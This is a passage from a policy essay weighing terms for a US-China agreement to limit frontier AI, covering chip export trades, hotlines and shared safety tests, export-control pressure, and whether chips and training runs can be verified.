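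The United States has also given up some of its bargaining power for money. In December 2025 Trump allowed exports to China of the H200, a chip nearly six times as powerful as the best one Nvidia could previously sell there. In exchange the US government asked for 25% of the revenue rather than any restraint in AI. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, noted reports that Beijing would restrict purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from its subsidy programmes. Chip controls did not come up at the May 2026 summit, partly because China had become less anxious for relief as it pursued self-sufficiency, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). Chinese AI companies still say they are short of computing power, so they may want American chips more than their government does.

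The United States would give up less by offering China older models, but Chinese developers could learn from them and catch up faster. Sharing AI's economic benefits would carry less military risk, but China would have to trust Washington to keep sharing them. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which Mallaby thinks might become a model for AI, gives reason to doubt such promises. Most countries gave up nuclear weapons under it partly because the nuclear powers promised to move towards disarmament. More than half a century later, the arsenals are growing again, and the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. A weaker side would therefore be wise to ask for benefits as it complies.

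Many American experts would not offer China chips in exchange for its consent. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) rejects any trade of "chips for safety" and considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would keep export controls out of the talks.

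### Measures that cap nothing

Hotlines, shared safety tests and warnings about accidents cannot lock either country into an inferior position, because both remain free to keep developing AI. They also require the stronger side to give up little. Singer would start with methods for testing whether models could cause extreme harm. He cites the Shanghai AI Lab, whose test results an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his own company's. Each side would have to withhold some information, such as specialist biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

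The two countries have begun to do this, with an AI incident channel and a dialogue on nuclear risks. It is less clear that such measures lead to limits. The American-Soviet hotline of 1963 came nine years before the first limits on strategic missiles, and there may be less time to agree on limits for AI.

The Center for American Progress proposes, among other steps, that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require them to slow development. This could link talks to limits. CCTV had asked for a similar distinction between security threats and ordinary technological competition. Neither side would have to stop anything when it signed. If a dangerous capability later triggered the agreement, it would probably appear in an American model first, so the United States would have to slow down before China did. That should appeal to China, but it also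 gives the United States a reason to define the threat narrowly.

### Pressure instead of concessions

McGuire would make refusal less attractive to China instead of offering it better terms. He wants tighter export controls to widen the American lead in AI, and argues that a larger lead would make Beijing more interested in an agreement. He thinks China would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American models could detect cheating and help punish it. He rejects letting China catch up as a gamble on its goodwill. He also opposes waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, which he thinks would mean gambling on a disaster.

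This would leave China in the weaker position but make having no limit more frightening to it than having one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to share part of this view. In May he said he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is, according to Domino Theory.

Mallaby doubts that controls can produce such a lead, and thinks how quickly a country puts AI to use may matter more than a few months' advantage. McGuire blames loopholes such as smuggling and cloud access. If he is right, strict controls could do more than the results so far suggest. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy, warns that publicly treating Chinese AI progress as illicit will make technical talks on safety harder.

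A larger lead would also give Washington less reason to accept limits on itself. In the LessWrong race model, a leader with a 75% chance of winning would prefer a halt once the risk of losing control reached about 5%. If pressure raised its chance of winning to 95%, that threshold would rise to about 9%. McGuire's plan depends on the United States agreeing to restrain itself just after it has worked hard to get far ahead.

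### Can AI be counted and capped?

All the terms that involve limits assume that inspectors can measure AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a National Institute for Public Policy article, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call this a category error. They argue that arms control counts and caps weapons, but AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They say nobody can inspect or cap the computing time, model weights and engineering talent that the competition depends on. They would instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people for as long as the United States and its allies control them, which Dodge and Hochberg estimate will be five to ten years.

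They are right that a treaty could not reliably count weights or talent, and that uses are hard to tell apart. But their objection is weaker for chips, which come from fewer than 20 advanced factories. Their own policy of export controls also depends on tracking chips. If inspectors could not follow chips with both governments' help, American officials would find it even harder to follow them against China's wishes. However, export controls can slow China even if some chips get through, while a treaty might fail if either side hid enough of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that progress in distributed training might let 20 hidden sites of 5,000 chips each work together like one site of 100,000. Each site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to reveal it.

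Dodge and Hochberg also think China wants AI arms control, because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it cheated. The nuclear refusal suggests the opposite. If they are right, winning China's consent would be easier than giving the United States a reason to trust China.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk with China but sign nothing. The think tank supports crisis channels and voluntary norms, but fears that binding limits would hold back whichever country honours them. It cites Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty after other navies had spent years planning around its limits. It also cites the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated by secretly building a huge weapons programme.

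Japan is the weaker example, because it gave two years' notice and its departure ended the treaty for everyone. The Soviet case is more worrying, but it mainly shows the danger of an unverified ban, because the convention had no inspections. R Street also argues that AI has nothing like naval tonnage to count, since a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities. The main proposals count chips and training operations instead. Those measures are also imperfect and will become less informative each year as methods improve, but tonnage did not capture everything that mattered about a fleet either.

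### When the leader refuses

The terms most likely to win China over are often those that would alarm the United States. A deep American cut, a ceiling China can reach or a supply of chips would reduce a lead that Washington regards as protection. R Street warns that other countries could use American restraint to catch up with or overtake the United States. Aarne and Petrie recognise that a leader with a good enough chance of winning might refuse an agreement, and suggest that the follower could offer the leader concessions.

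China has concessions to offer. It could open its data centers to closer inspection each time its chip allowance rose, which would help offset the shorter warning Washington would have of a breakout. It could restrict the release of dangerous open-weight models, or act against companies that distil American models. On nuclear weapons, it could declare its warhead count and halt its buildup before the American cuts were complete. With these concessions, China would give up some secrecy or some freedom to catch up, so it would need to trust the United States to follow with its side of the bargain.

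In September 2026, Bessent gave a simpler reason for American reluctance: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A public Chinese offer to stop at the same level would test whether he meant it, and the United States could test his claim about China by publicly offering to stop first.
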